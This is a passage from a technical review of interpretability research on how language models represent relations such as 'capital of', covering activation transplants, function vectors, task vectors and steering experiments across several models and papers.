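Of the components that contributed most to the answer, 57% were the same after the transplant as in the ordinary run. Repeating the measurement on identical prompts gave an overlap of 73 to 83%, so measurement noise doesn't account for all of the difference. Overall, though, the later layers seem to treat a transplanted question much like a real one. The check covers one model and one reading task, and nobody appears to have repeated it for facts such as capitals, where the answer isn't in the prompt.

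### Transplanting at the relation words

An experimenter can also swap the relation at its source, before it reaches the final token. Wang and Xu (2025), in *Functional Abstraction of Knowledge Recall in Large Language Models*, treat recall as a function call in which the subject is the input, the relation is the function body and the attribute is the return value. For "The capital of France is", this would be capital_of(France) = Paris.

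They located each part with noise experiments on Llama-2-7B and Mistral-7B, using 26 types of fact. Restoring vectors at the relation words in the early to middle layers repaired a noised relation, and restoring vectors at the subject words repaired a noised subject. When they noised both, restoring vectors at the final token in the middle to late layers brought the answer back. Based on these results, they chose three sets of vectors: the subject words in layers 0 to 14, the relation words in layers 0 to 10, and the final token in layers 15 to 31.

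They then swapped each set between prompts and checked whether the model answered as it would if they had rewritten the prompt itself. For example, if the donor prompt asks for Japan's capital and the receiver prompt asks for France's currency, a relation swap succeeds if the model answers "Paris".

| Relation | Subject words swapped | Relation words swapped | Both swapped | Final token swapped |
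|---|---|---|---|---|
| Country to capital | 97.1% | 93.6% | 91.1% | 100.0% |
| Landmark to country | 93.8% | 92.3% | 91.7% | 100.0% |
| Product to company | 92.4% | 92.9% | 89.2% | 99.1% |
| Company to headquarters | 93.6% | 93.1% | 91.3% | 99.4% |

*Share of swaps that had the same effect as rewriting the prompt, for prompts of the form "The capital of France is", from Wang and Xu.*

Some of these numbers would be high however the model recalls facts. Swapping the vectors at the relation words before the first layer is the same as typing different words, and swapping the final token's vector near the last layer moves the finished answer. Swapping the subject and the relation together replaces almost the whole prompt. The single swaps are informative mainly because they show that the model's use of "capital" in these early layers doesn't depend on which country was in the donor prompt.

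The test is harder when the subject comes first. In "Given Japan, its capital is", the vector at "capital" could carry information about Japan into the question about France. The relation swap still worked 93 to 95% of the time with this word order, slightly better than with the other, so whatever the relation words absorb from one subject doesn't stop them from working with another.

These results also help explain why final-token transplants must be made at about layer 9 or later. Wang and Xu found that the relation words still mattered up to about layer 10, so the receiver's own relation words can add competing information after an earlier transplant.

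Wang and Xu conclude that the three sets of vectors work as separate functional components. The swaps support this to the extent that an experimenter can exchange the relation and keep the subject. But the comparison with a function does little to explain how the model produces "Paris", because both a staged-retrieval model and an additive one would pass these tests.

### What a successful transplant proves

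When transplanting the final token's vector into a question about France's currency makes the model answer with the capital instead, that vector is sufficient to set the relation for the layers above it. The strongest evidence comes from subject-only prompts, because "France →" contains no relation words that could have helped.

A successful transplant doesn't show that the model normally relies on the final token's vector alone. Testing this would require erasing the relation from that vector at, say, layer 10, leaving the rest of the prompt unchanged, and checking whether the model still answers "Paris". If it did, a later layer must have supplied the relation again.

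The request itself need not reach the final token. *How VLMs Plan What's Next* (2026) describes transplants in vision-language models, which answer questions about images. In roughly the first half of the layers tested, transplanting the vector at the word that names a shape made the model answer the donor's question about the receiver's image. Transplants at the colon that ended the prompt instead moved what the paper calls a pointer and then, from layer 30, the donor's finished answer. For the tokens between that word and the colon, transplanting any one token's vector left the answer unchanged, apparently because the information was spread over several tokens.

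A transplant also gives little evidence about how the model encodes the relation, because it moves all of the vector's thousands of components together. "Capital of" might be one direction or a combination of several, such as one for "a city comes next" and another for "the seat of government", and the output would be "Paris" in either case. Adding Agarwal's average directions in the middle layers usually switched the relation, so a single direction is often enough to switch it there. But this doesn't show that the model uses only that direction.

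The layer where transplants start to work isn't necessarily the layer that computes the relation. Replacing the whole vector also replaces everything earlier layers have added to it, as *Tool Calling is Linearly Readable and Steerable in Language Models* (2026) points out.

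## Does the relation code trigger retrieval or promote answers directly?

When a transplant makes a model answer "Paris" to a question about France's language, the layers above still have to turn the moved vector into that word. They could do this in at least three ways:

- The relation code is a trigger. It changes what later layers do with the subject, for example by making certain attention heads attend more strongly to "France" and copy Paris from there.
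- The code is an offset. The final token already represents France, and adding the code turns that representation into one of Paris.
- The code promotes an answer class. It raises the scores of all capitals, and Paris comes first because other components raise the scores of things connected with France.

| | Trigger | Offset | Answer class |
|---|---|---|---|
| Depth at which adding the code works | only before the later layers have finished processing the subject | after the subject has reached the final token, up to the last layer | any depth, including the last layer |
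| Cyclic relations (big → small, small → big) | possible | impossible | possible if the subject's own contribution already favours its opposite |
| Words the code decodes to | need not be answers | answers go up, subjects go down | members of the class, such as London and Rome |
| Words that gain when the code is added | answers that fit this subject | the same words for every subject | the same words for every subject |

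*What each role predicts when an experimenter adds the code to the final token.*

Offsets and answer classes are similar because both add a fixed amount to each word's score. A real relation code could also steer attention heads while slightly raising the scores of all capitals.

Most of the evidence concerns function vectors, which come from prompts with worked examples. Todd and colleagues argue that these vectors are triggers and give three reasons to think they can't be offsets.

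### The antonym proof

Suppose a single vector v turned every word into its antonym. Then

big + v = small and small + v = big

If adding a fixed offset v turned "big" into "small" and "small" into "big", then big + 2v would equal big, so v would be zero and the two words would have the same vector. No fixed offset can therefore map two different words to each other, but the antonym function vector seems to reverse meaning in both directions. With the same vector added, GPT-J gave "deterioration" for "improvement", which goes from good to bad, and "heal" for "injure", which goes from bad to good.

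The equations require an exact match, but the argument still holds in a real model, where the right word only has to score highest. An offset that acts directly on the word's representation changes the score of "small" minus the score of "big" by the same amount whichever word it starts from. However, it would have to raise this difference to turn "big" into "small" and lower it to turn "small" into "big".

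The same reasoning covers longer cycles. If adding v turned each day of the week into the next, adding it seven times would return to the starting day, so 7v, and therefore v, would be zero. Todd and colleagues extracted one vector for "next item" and another for "previous item", using a mixture of days, months, letters, numbers and Roman numerals. Given "Sunday", "December" or "z" without a vector, GPT-J repeated the input. With the next-item vector it answered "Monday", "January" and "a", and with the previous-item vector "Saturday", "November" and "y". Both vectors clearly improved accuracy in GPT-J and in three sizes of Llama 2.

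The proof rules out one fixed offset acting directly on word representations, but not every additive mechanism. Suppose some attention heads copy related words from "big" and favour "small" over "big" itself. A vector that raised all adjectives above filler words such as "the" would then produce "small". The same vector would produce "big" from "small", because the subject's contribution would change.

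"Capital of" isn't cyclic either, so the proof doesn't directly cover it. The proof applies to capitals only if function vectors for facts work the same way as those for antonyms, and the decoded words give some reason to doubt that.

### Why late injection fails

The second argument is that function vectors do almost nothing when added in late layers. In the largest Llama 2, their effect drops around layer 48 of 80. The drop is sharpest in the largest models, where the vectors are otherwise most effective.

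Anything added to the residual stream persists to the output, so an offset should work in the last layers as well as in the middle ones. Todd and colleagues conclude that their vector depends on nonlinear computation in the middle layers, whereas the offsets that Merullo and colleagues found act late.

The drop also counts against the answer-class role, since directly promoting capitals doesn't need any later layers. It could instead occur because residual stream vectors tend to grow with depth, so an addition of fixed size matters less in later layers. But gradual growth should produce a gradual decline, not the sharp drop observed. Scaling up the added vector in the later layers would test this explanation.

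The location of the drop is also consistent with the code being a trigger. If the code starts extraction from the subject, it should stop working once extraction is over. In Agarwal's transplants, the subject began to control the final token a little under two thirds of the way through the layers of both Llama models. Function vectors lose their effect at a similar relative depth. This is only suggestive because the two measurements come from different models and prompts, but it would be easy to make both in one model.

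The depth argument has a gap because accuracy only counts cases where the right word ranks first. A vector added in a late layer could raise the scores of all capitals without lifting any of them above the model's default continuation, leaving accuracy at zero. Measuring those scores after a late injection would show whether the vector promotes capitals as a class.

### Rebuilding a vector from its words

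The third argument is based on the words that function vectors decode to. Todd and colleagues applied GPT-J's output layer to each vector. The top words were "Moscow", "Bangkok", "Paris", "London" and "Madrid" for country-to-capital, and "basketball", "football" and "soccer" for athletes and their sports, as the answer-class role predicts. But the prediction fails for other tasks, since the antonym vector decoded to words such as "negate" and "counterpart", and the English-to-French vector decoded to meaningless fragments.

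They then tested whether the decoded words account for the effect by optimising a new vector to decode to the same probabilities as the original function vector, over either its top 100 words or the whole vocabulary of about 50,000. If a function vector works only by promoting those words, the new vector should work equally well in zero-shot prompts.

| Task | Original vector | Rebuilt from top 100 words | Rebuilt from all words |
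|---|---|---|---|
| Country to capital | 83.2% | 58.1% | 29.0% |
| Singular to plural | 47.0% | 23.3% | 27.4% |
| Capitalizing a word | 70.5% | 5.7% | 51.5% |
| Antonym | 48.2% | 4.8% | 39.6% |
| English to French | 44.7% | 4.8% | 42.0% |
| Present to past tense | 19.7% | 4.4% | 6.8% |

*Zero-shot accuracy in GPT-J, from Todd and colleagues.*

For four of the six tasks, a vector specified only by the 100 words the function vector promotes most is almost useless. Todd and colleagues take this to mean that function vectors contain information beyond the words they promote. But for country-to-capital, such a vector reached 58.1%, about 70% of the original vector's accuracy. So class promotion seems to explain a good part of the effect for the one factual relation tested, and generalizing from antonyms to facts is risky.

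The last column is harder to interpret. Oddly, matching the whole vocabulary did worse on capitals than matching 100 words, though both figures varied widely between runs (standard deviations of 15 to 19 points). A match over 50,000 words determines most of a vector with only 4,096 components. A good rebuild is therefore close to a copy of the original, so it isn't surprising that English to French nearly recovered. But decoding normalises a vector before scoring the words, which loses the original's length, so a rebuilt vector could point in the right direction and still fail because it is too short or too long.

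Even the 58.1% result doesn't prove that the vector acts directly on the output. A list of capitals contains nothing about South Africa, so something else in the model had to select Pretoria. Later attention heads might respond to the "capital city" content by using information about the country, in which case the rebuilt vector is a trigger that happens to decode to capitals. Adding the rebuilt vector in late layers would distinguish these explanations, because only a direct effect on the output would remain there.

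### Which words gain from the vector

Todd and colleagues measured log-probabilities and found that the capitals vector promoted Syrian cities in general. These measurements also test the last row of the predictions table. If the vector promoted words directly, the words it decodes to should gain the most log-probability, whatever the subject.

In two examples, the relation vector raised the correct answer much more than the other tokens. For South Africa, the country-to-capital vector raised the first fragment of Pretoria by 4.7, London by 1.3, Moscow by 1.1 and Madrid by 0.2. If these are natural logarithms, the fragment of Pretoria became about 110 times more likely and London less than four times. For "advertisement", the English-to-French vector raised "ann" and "pub", the beginnings of *annonce* and *publicité*, by 7.6 and 6.1, while the fragments the vector itself decodes to barely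 moved.

The gain therefore depends mostly on the subject, and neither a direct offset nor a direct push towards a class can explain that. Todd and colleagues published only a few such examples, but the differences are large. The first fragments of Johannesburg and Durban also gained 4.2 and 4.0, so the vector seems to trigger retrieval of a country's cities in general, as with Syria.

So function vectors in GPT-J seem best described as triggers that also somewhat promote the class of possible answers. What they trigger is still unclear.

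### A task vector as one blended example

Dong, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Task Vectors in In-Context Learning*, conjecture that a task vector acts in the later layers as a single demonstration, a weighted sum of the original ones. After "Japan → Tokyo, Egypt → Cairo", the vector at the last arrow would hold a blend of the two countries paired with a blend of the two capitals. Inserting it into the prompt "France →" would be like giving the model that blended pair as its one example.

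The conjecture comes from the mathematics of simplified transformers with linear attention, which learn to infer a hidden matrix W from pairs of x and y = Wx. When a separate arrow token stands between x and y, the arrows in the trained models collect weighted sums of the pairs. If x̄ and ȳ are the blended input and output, a one-layer model's prediction for a new input is proportional to

ȳ × (x̄ · x)

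The term in brackets is a single number, so every prediction is a multiple of ȳ. Mathematicians call such a mapping rank-one.

One testable consequence is that a task vector should fail on tasks that mix a mapping with its reverse, such as changing lower-case letters to upper case and upper-case to lower case. If a rank-one mapping takes x to y and also takes y back to x, both must lie along the same line, so y = kx for some number k. Applying the mapping again gives x = k²x, so k is 1 or −1. The only exceptions should therefore be copying (y = x) and reversing a vector's sign (y = −x), which Dong and colleagues identify with antonyms.

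| Task | Task vector, one direction | Ten examples, both directions | Task vector, both directions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lower case ↔ upper case | 91% | 100% | 55% |
| Verb ↔ "-ing" form | 95% | 80% | 41% |
| Singular ↔ plural | 78% | 76% | 51% |
| English ↔ French | 84% | 54% | 35% |
| Antonyms | – | 83% | 73% |
| Copying a letter | – | 100% | 98% |

*Accuracy in Llama-7B, from Dong and colleagues. The one-direction column gives the direction from the first item to the second.*

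The results match the prediction. The match is clearest for letters, where the model scored perfectly with ten examples but close to chance with the vector, which produced the right letter without distinguishing upper from lower case. The match is weaker for translation, because the model also did badly with all the examples in the prompt. The antonym result fits the proof above, since a matrix can flip a vector's sign and an offset can't.

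But the mathematics can't be literally true of Llama. If every prediction were a multiple of one vector, Paris, Tokyo and Cairo would all lie along the same line and no task vector could produce capitals, yet task vectors in Llama-13B reached 68.8% on knowledge tasks. The model must be getting the individual capitals from what it learned in training, and the linear models in the theory have no such stored knowledge. A simpler explanation for the failures on mixed tasks is that a compact vector made from examples in both directions might encode only "same letter, change something", without specifying which change goes with which input.

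The comparison with a single real example is also mixed. On knowledge tasks, Llama-13B scored 68.8% with the vector and 69.5% with one ordinary example. On grammatical tasks, it scored 85.2% with the vector and 56.2% with one example. This doesn't refute the conjecture, because a blend of ten examples may be better than any one of them, but the claim that a vector works as well as one example isn't very precise.

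If the conjecture is roughly right, the vector acts as a kind of trigger, because it has no effect until later layers compare the query with it. Dong and colleagues found that, just before the layer where transplants worked best, the final arrow drew on the outputs of the examples, which fits the conjecture. The conjecture doesn't extend easily to "The capital of France is", which has no examples to blend.

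### Steering when the answer isn't readable

A vector that triggers retrieval need not resemble the answer, so some vectors should change a model's behaviour even when the answer can't be decoded from the middle layers. *Steerable but Not Decodable* (Nadaf, 2026) reports such cases in base and instruction-tuned versions of Llama-3.1-8B, Gemma-2-9B and Mistral-7B, across 12 tasks.

Nadaf uses the term function vectors for vectors made differently, by subtracting the final token's average state after 15 incorrect examples from its average state after 15 correct ones. Nadaf counted steering as a success if accuracy exceeded 10% at the best layer and strength, and counted the answer as readable if, without steering, the logit lens placed it among its top ten words at some layer in more than 10% of prompts.

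Steering and the lens both worked in 58 of the 72 combinations of model and task, only steering worked in 10, only the lens worked in 3, and neither worked in one. Nadaf had expected the opposite, that the lens would often find answers that steering couldn't produce. On Llama, steering worked best in layers 2 to 8 on tasks such as capitals and plurals, while answers became readable only in layers 28 to 32. This delay is what we would expect if the vectors trigger retrieval.

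"Not decodable" here means only that the answer could not be read with the logit lens. Nadaf didn't train a linear probe or a tuned lens, so the relation may well be linearly decodable from the same vectors. The logit lens is also least reliable in early layers. This weakens Nadaf's argument that vectors with over 90% steering accuracy encode instructions because they decode to meaningless fragments.

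The most striking case is capitals in the base Llama model, where steering reached 88% but the logit lens found the capital in at most 5.6% of unsteered prompts. Even after successful steering, the lens figure never rose above 7.8%. That low figure is hard to believe as a fact about the model's internals, because the logit lens at the last layer is the model's prediction of the next token. If Nadaf included the last layer in the steered runs, as in the unsteered ones, the scoring is the most likely explanation. Steering succeeded if the capital appeared anywhere in five generated tokens, whereas the lens test required the capital's first token to be the very next one, so the model may have been writing something else first.

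Another problem is that each prompt names the task, as in "The capital of France is". Without steering, the base Llama model gave the capital in only 8% of prompts, but with five examples it did so in 84%, so it knew most of the capitals. The vector may mainly have made the model answer immediately, without supplying the relation.

Nadaf also found that when steering worked, the answer often became readable in Mistral's residual stream, but readability hardly changed in Llama and Gemma for the tasks that had been unreadable. For object colours in the instruction-tuned Mistral, with one prompt template, the share of readable answers rose from 1.2% to 91.8%. Nadaf suggests that the vectors write answer information into the stream in Mistral and redirect attention or MLP layers in the other two. Another possibility is that Mistral gave the answer as its first word more often. Scoring the steering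 and readability tests on the same token would distinguish these explanations.

### Facts supplied at the final token

In staged retrieval, a relation code that acts as a trigger would make attention heads extract the attribute from the subject's enriched vector. *Multiple Streams of Relation Extraction* (Nief, Richardson and colleagues, 2025) shows that this isn't the only route, at least for recently learned facts.

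They fine-tuned four models (Gemma, Llama 3, GPT-2 XL and Pythia-2.8b) on about 1,000 invented films, each starring real actors. They then tested whether the models could name the co-star when prompted with "*actor* stars in a movie with". To find out where a model adds the new fact, they processed some tokens with the fine-tuned weights and the others with the original weights. Unlike a transplant, this leaves the earlier layers' computation in place.

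If only the final token uses fine-tuned weights, the first actor's vector comes from a model that was not trained on the film, so fine-tuning can't have added the co-star to it. Gemma still had the right name among its top five words in 53% of cases, compared with 100% when every token used the fine-tuned weights. Using fine-tuned weights at both the actor and the final token recovered nearly all of the performance in all four models, while using them everywhere except those two places recovered almost none.

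The final token can therefore supply an attribute that isn't in the subject's vector. The actor's identity still has to reach that token, which can happen through attention, but the fact itself comes from weights that act there. This resembles Merullo and colleagues' account, except that a single offset can't convert subject to attribute here. The films are invented, so no common direction leads from actors to co-stars, and late layers have to respond to each actor individually. Raising the scores of all actors also wouldn't put the right one in the top five so often.

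Nief and colleagues traced this route to MLP layers in the last quarter of the network and to the attention output matrix, which writes the heads' results into the residual stream. They compared two models trained on film facts, but only one had seen the tested pairs in the order the question required. Moving just these MLP layers and this matrix between the models recovered most of the effect at the final token. Leaving the matrix out of the transfer reduced top-five accuracy by 29% in Gemma and 41% in Llama 3.

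A further experiment combined parts of three models. Attention at the actor and the final token came from a model fine-tuned on films with different people, while the output matrix and the MLP layers at the final token came from the model that had learned the tested facts. The combination scored 63% in Gemma and 34% in Llama 3. Attention that has learned only the general form of the question can therefore work with stored facts it wasn't trained on, much as a relation code should.

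The route was much weaker in GPT-2 XL and Pythia, the models that much of the evidence for staged retrieval and for the additive view comes from. With fine-tuned weights only at the actor, GPT-2 XL reached 28%. Newer models may rely more on the final token, but this is a guess because the four models differ in many ways. Gentler fine-tuning lowered the scores for each route alone, so 53% may overstate how well the final token works by itself for facts learned in ordinary training.

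The experiments also used a single relation, so they don't show what a relation code does, but they do show that it could trigger retrieval in two ways. "Capital of" might steer attention towards France's stored attributes, or it might change how MLP layers at the final token respond to "France". Evidence that a code needs later layers, such as the failure of late injection, doesn't distinguish between the two.

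### How to catch a trigger in the act

To show that a relation code triggers retrieval, an experimenter would have to observe a change in the components that perform it. For attention heads, the change would be in the attention weights, because a code at the final token can affect how strongly a head attends to the subject but not what it copies from there.

Suppose the prompt is "The capital of Australia is" and the experimenter adds a code for "official language of" at layer 10. If the model answers "English", the experimenter can repeat the run with the later attention weights held at their original values. If the model no longer answers "English", the code was working by changing those weights. Otherwise, the experimenter can also hold the outputs of the later MLP layers at the final token fixed. If the answer is still "English", it must come from a direct contribution to the score, either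 from the code alone or from the code combined with what the heads were already copying.

The other half of the test is to remove the code. In an ordinary run of the capital question, the experimenter would replace the code with its average over many relations, then look at the heads that normally extract "Canberra". If the code triggers these heads, they should attend less to "Australia" and contribute less to "Canberra". If they behave as before and the model gets the answer wrong only because other words now outscore "Canberra", the code was promoting a class of answers. If the answer doesn't change, the model has another copy of the relation or never needed this one.

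Nobody seems to have both added and removed a relation code in a factual question posed in words while observing the attention heads that read the subject, though Variengien and Winsor, Niwa and colleagues, and Yin and Steinhardt have each done part of this.

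## Is the code the same across wordings, languages and models?

A prompt can ask for a capital with an unfinished sentence ("The capital of France is"), an instruction ("Map a country to its capital city") or a list of examples, such as Japan paired with Tokyo. Given France, a capable model answers "Paris" each time, but it may represent the request differently at the final token in each case. Function vectors come from lists of examples, so evidence from them applies to worded requests only if both kinds of prompt produce much the same code.

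Researchers compare codes by checking whether the vectors point in similar directions, whether the same attention heads produce them, and whether one vector works in place of the other. These tests can give conflicting results. Two vectors at right angles can have the same effect if later layers respond to both, and one head can produce different vectors in different prompts.

### Rewording a question

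Small changes in wording seem to matter little. Nadaf wrote eight templates for each of 12 tasks. The past-tense templates included "The past tense of walk is", "Yesterday I walk, so I" and the code-like "past_tense(walk) =". For each template, Nadaf computed a vector by taking the final token's average state on 15 prompts with worked examples and subtracting its average state on the same prompts without them. Nadaf then added each vector to prompts in the task's other seven templates. The vectors transferred with little loss in six models, and the failures came from vectors that were weak to begin with.

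Success on "Yesterday I walk, so I" is better evidence than success on the other two, because that sentence never names the task.

*Decomposing how prompting steers behavior* (2026) measures how a model's internal representation of a text changes with the question. For Llama-3-8B-Instruct, it fits the change that occurs when the question switches from the text's topic to its emotion. In most layers, this change was largely stable across three paraphrases of the emotion question. The paper describes the model's states but does not test whether they control the answer.

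### Instructions and examples

In *Do different prompting methods yield a common task representation in language models?*, Davidson, Gureckis and colleagues (2025) extracted function vectors from instructions. They had a large model write instructions for 50 tasks, including country-to-capital, and kept the five that worked best for each task.

Instructions contain no examples to shuffle, so Davidson and colleagues created the damaged prompts by replacing the instruction with uninformative text of similar length and probability. For the instruction "Country to capital city correlation", the replacements included random tokens, the Wikipedia fragment "A major German defensive position" and an instruction from another task, "Create a plural from this". They then selected the top 20 heads and summed their average outputs, as in the original method.

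Adding the resulting vector a third of the way through the network raised accuracy on prompts without an instruction from below 20% to above 50% in the best models. An instruction, like a set of examples, therefore produces a compact vector that works even when the prompt doesn't state the task.

The two vectors come mostly from different heads. Of the top 20 heads for each kind of prompt, seven were the same in Llama-3.2-3B and four in Llama-3.1-8B, in both the base and instruction-tuned versions. Two random sets of 20 would share fewer than one head on average, so the overlap is small but above chance.

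Some of the difference may come from the method. In these four models, the average effect of the top heads for examples was 2.2 to 4.8 times that of the top heads for instructions, which suggests that the models spread the task over more heads when given instructions. If many heads each contribute a little, a list of the top 20 is partly arbitrary, and the overlap would be low even if the mechanisms were similar.

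Davidson and colleagues also tried using one kind of prompt to choose the heads and the other to record their outputs. Both combinations worked less well than using the same kind of prompt for both steps. Choosing heads with instructions and recording their outputs on examples usually worked better than the reverse. The researchers conclude that the heads that infer a task from instructions play a minor role in inferring it from examples, while the main heads for examples are less useful for instructions.

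Adding both vectors at once worked better than adding either alone in three of the four models, as expected if they carry different information. But adding the same vector twice did about as well in some cases, so part of the gain comes from the stronger intervention.

*Shared Lexical Task Representations Explain Behavioral Variability In LLMs* reaches a conclusion more favourable to a shared code, using a different set of heads. Transplanting these heads' outputs from one prompt style to another had similar effects whichever style the outputs came from. The transplants recovered between about 10% and 90% of the model's performance, depending on the task. The two papers select heads by different criteria, so their results don't contradict each other. Davidson and colleagues accept that their method's failure to find a common representation doesn't prove that none exists.

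### Open questions and multiple choice

The same relation can also appear in a multiple-choice question, where the model has to output a letter. In *Causality ≠ Invariance*, Opiełka, Rosenbusch and Stevenson (2026) compared three formats: worked examples in English, worked examples in French or Spanish, and multiple-choice examples in English. They tested seven relations in Llama 3.1 (8 and 70 billion parameters) and Qwen 2.5 (7 and 72 billion). The relations included antonyms, synonyms, causes and effects, and past tenses, but not "capital of".

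They ranked the attention heads in two ways. One was the usual causal ranking for function vectors. The other ignores the answer and measures whether a head's output depends on the relation regardless of format:

1. Record the head's output at the final token for all 1,050 prompts.
2. Compute the cosine similarity between the outputs for every pair of prompts.
3. Make a second table with a 1 for every pair that shares a relation, whatever the format, and a 0 for every other pair.
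4. Calculate the rank correlation between the two tables.

A head scores highly if its outputs for antonym prompts in English, in French and in multiple-choice format resemble one another more than they resemble its outputs for synonym prompts. Opiełka and colleagues sum the outputs of the top heads in this second ranking and call the result a concept vector.

| Heads taken from each ranking | Llama 3.1 8B | Llama 3.1 70B | Qwen 2.5 7B | Qwen 2.5 72B |
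|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 20 | 1 | 0 | 4 | 1 |
| 100 | 28 | 6 | 39 | 13 |

*Number of heads that appear in both rankings, from Opiełka and colleagues.*

The two rankings share almost none of their strongest heads, but they overlap further down. In Llama 3.1 8B, their top 100 heads have 28 in common, compared with about ten for two random sets of that size.

Function vectors grouped mainly by format. In the 70-billion-parameter Llama, vectors from the same format had an average cosine similarity of 0.90, even across different relations. Vectors for the same relation were nearly at right angles when one came from open-ended prompts and the other from multiple choice. The grouping remained when the multiple-choice prompts asked for the word itself instead of a letter, so the difference in answer type doesn't fully explain it. Concept vectors grouped mainly by relation, though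 they kept some trace of the format.

To compare the vectors' effects, Opiełka and colleagues mixed examples of two tasks in one prompt, such as English antonyms followed by English-to-French translations. Without intervention, the model usually continued with the translation. They then added an antonym vector, taken from one of the three formats, to the final token. For the query "salty", the words that gained most probability were:

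| Source of the antonym vector | Function vector | Concept vector |
|---|---|---|
| English examples | "sweet", +56 points | "sweet", +49 points |
| French examples | "su", as in *sucré*, +31 points | "sweet", +54 points |
| Multiple choice | an opening bracket, +53 points | "sweet", +35 points |

*Llama 3.1 70B, from Opiełka and colleagues.*

The function vector depended on the format of the prompts it came from. The one from French prompts promoted French antonyms, and the one from multiple-choice prompts promoted the bracket that comes before an answer's letter. The concept vector promoted the same English word each time. Across all the relations, function vectors had larger effects when the formats matched, while concept vectors had smaller but more consistent effects.

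Concept vectors did almost nothing in prompts that contained only the query. A concept vector can apparently strengthen a relation only if the relation is already in the prompt. This makes it a poor candidate for the code that sets the relation, even though it is the more abstract of the two. Opiełka and colleagues suggest that the concept-vector heads may detect a relation that other heads then carry out, or may be a backup.

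One experiment suggests that these vectors share a function even though they are at right angles. Opiełka and colleagues moved individual heads' outputs between formats in the largest Llama. The best head's output from multiple-choice prompts raised the right answer's probability by 23 points in damaged English open-ended prompts. In the opposite direction, the best head's output raised it by only 2 points, perhaps because restoring the relation doesn't help the model find the matching letter. The heads identified by these transplants were again function-vector heads and never the top concept-vector heads.

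A function vector can depend on format and still be a relation code, because a relation code only has to be independent of the subject. But this dependence means a model may have several codes for one relation.

### Other languages

In *Exploring Language-Agnosticity in Function Vectors*, Laiyk, Gallego and colleagues (2026) tested whether a vector for translating English into one language also helps with translating into others. They extracted vectors for French, German and Spanish from Gemma-2-2B, Llama-3.2-3B and Tiny Aya, a small multilingual model. They added each vector to the model's activations on prompts without examples and measured how far the correct translations of 120 English words into ten languages rose in the model's ranking.

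Every language benefited, including Arabic, Hindi and Japanese, and the gains were largest in the middle layers. Adding a translation vector to Gemma's run on "spoon" boosted words including Russian *ложка*, Portuguese *colher* and French *cuillère*. The vectors for different target languages also came from many of the same heads, with eight of the top ten common to all the translation directions in Gemma, seven in Llama and six in Tiny Aya.

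Laiyk and colleagues describe this as a largely language-agnostic translation signal. It also means that the English-to-French vector doesn't specify French, so something else has to supply the target language. The capitals vector in GPT-J was similarly limited, since it promoted a country's cities in general. Both vectors transfer well partly because they are less specific than their names suggest.

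The measure is also lenient. As the researchers point out, a word that moves from 10,000th place to 5,000th shows a large gain but is still far from being the model's answer.

They also removed the vector's direction from the residual stream, which lowered the ranking of correct translations across languages but changed accuracy on general benchmarks by at most three points. This is one of the few removal experiments on a task code, and it suggests the direction is fairly specific to translation. However, if they used the same prompts without examples, the test doesn't show how much the model depends on the direction when a prompt clearly asks for a translation.

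All of these prompts start from English words, so they don't test whether the language of the question changes the code. *Cross-lingual Functional Vectors for Emotion Detection in Large Language Models* (2026) tests this for emotion classification, with examples in English, German, Chinese, Spanish and Russian. The five vectors point in highly similar directions, and vectors from one language work in others. The similarity is weaker evidence of a shared code than it seems, because Opiełka and colleagues found an average similarity of 0.90 even between vectors for different relations in the same type of question. A fair test would also compare the emotion vectors with vectors for another classification task.

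The transfer results are better evidence, and they are consistent with Fierro and colleagues' finding that a relation transplanted from an English prompt took effect in prompts in other languages.

### Other models

A vector from one model usually has no meaning in another, because the models learned separate internal coordinates and their vectors may not have the same number of dimensions. *Cross-model Transferability among Large Language Models on the Platonic Representations of Concepts* (2025) fits a linear map from one model's representations to another's and passes steering vectors through it. *Distributional Alignment as a Criterion for Designing Task Vectors in In-Context Learning* (2026) aligns a 72-billion-parameter Qwen model with a 7-billion-parameter one through the vocabulary they share.

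Instruction vectors may transfer between closely related models without a map. Davidson and colleagues took these vectors from post-trained models, which are further trained to follow instructions, and added them to the corresponding base models. Three base models then did nearly as well as their post-trained versions with the same vectors, but the Llama 3.2 models gained little or got slightly worse. The vectors seem to depend partly on post-training, since in the OLMo-2 family they became more effective after supervised fine-tuning and again after preference training, which teaches a model to favour responses people prefer.

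A weaker kind of sameness would be one method that works in every model, even if each model has its own vectors. *Steering off Course* (Da Silva, Sethuraman and colleagues, 2025) tested this in 36 models from 14 families, with 1.5 to 70 billion parameters. The study used 11 tasks, including antonyms, past tenses, country-to-capital and translation, and compared each model's accuracy with the vector to its accuracy with five examples.

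| Share of five-example accuracy reached | At least 50% | At least 75% | At least 90% | At least 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Function vector, default settings | 47% | 37% | 20% | 12% |
| Function vector, best settings | 76% | 68% | 52% | 28% |
| Task vector, best layer | 69% | 54% | 35% | 16% |

*Share of model-task combinations that reached each level, from Da Silva and colleagues.*

With default settings, only a fifth of the combinations came close to the accuracy that five examples gave. The best settings raised this to about half, but some of those successes are probably luck, because Da Silva and colleagues scored every setting on the same 50 word pairs and kept the highest result. They tried eight numbers of heads, eight strengths and every layer, or 2,048 settings in a 32-layer model.

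The failures followed no clear pattern by architecture. Translation from English into other languages was difficult in many models. Task vectors worked reasonably well in all seven tested models with at least 13 billion parameters. Function vectors worked better on average after post-training, while task vectors worked worse.

### Missing code or wrong settings?

If a vector fails, the model may not have a compact code for the task, or the experimenter may have used the wrong layer, number of heads or strength. In the search by Da Silva and colleagues, changing these settings more than doubled the share of combinations that reached 90%, which shows that settings account for many failures.

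For the relation "capital of", GPT-J came close to its best result with a function vector built from two attention heads, whereas Mistral-7B-v0.3 needed 128 heads before the vector had any effect. Mistral's accuracy kept improving up to 512 heads, half of its total. An experimenter who used ten heads in both models might conclude that Mistral has no code for this relation. The vector's strength also matters, because the sum of a few heads' outputs can be small compared with the residual stream. Laiyk and colleagues therefore scaled their vectors to the length of the stream at each layer.

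Post-training has opposite effects on function vectors and task vectors, which also suggests that the difference comes from the methods. If post-training created or destroyed a relation code, both should improve or both should get worse.

Even after the full search over settings, function vectors in nearly a quarter of the combinations failed to reach half of the five-example accuracy. In some of these models, the task may be represented across many layers and positions. Yang and colleagues showed with small transformers that two models can learn equally well from examples even if only one has a vector that works when transplanted.

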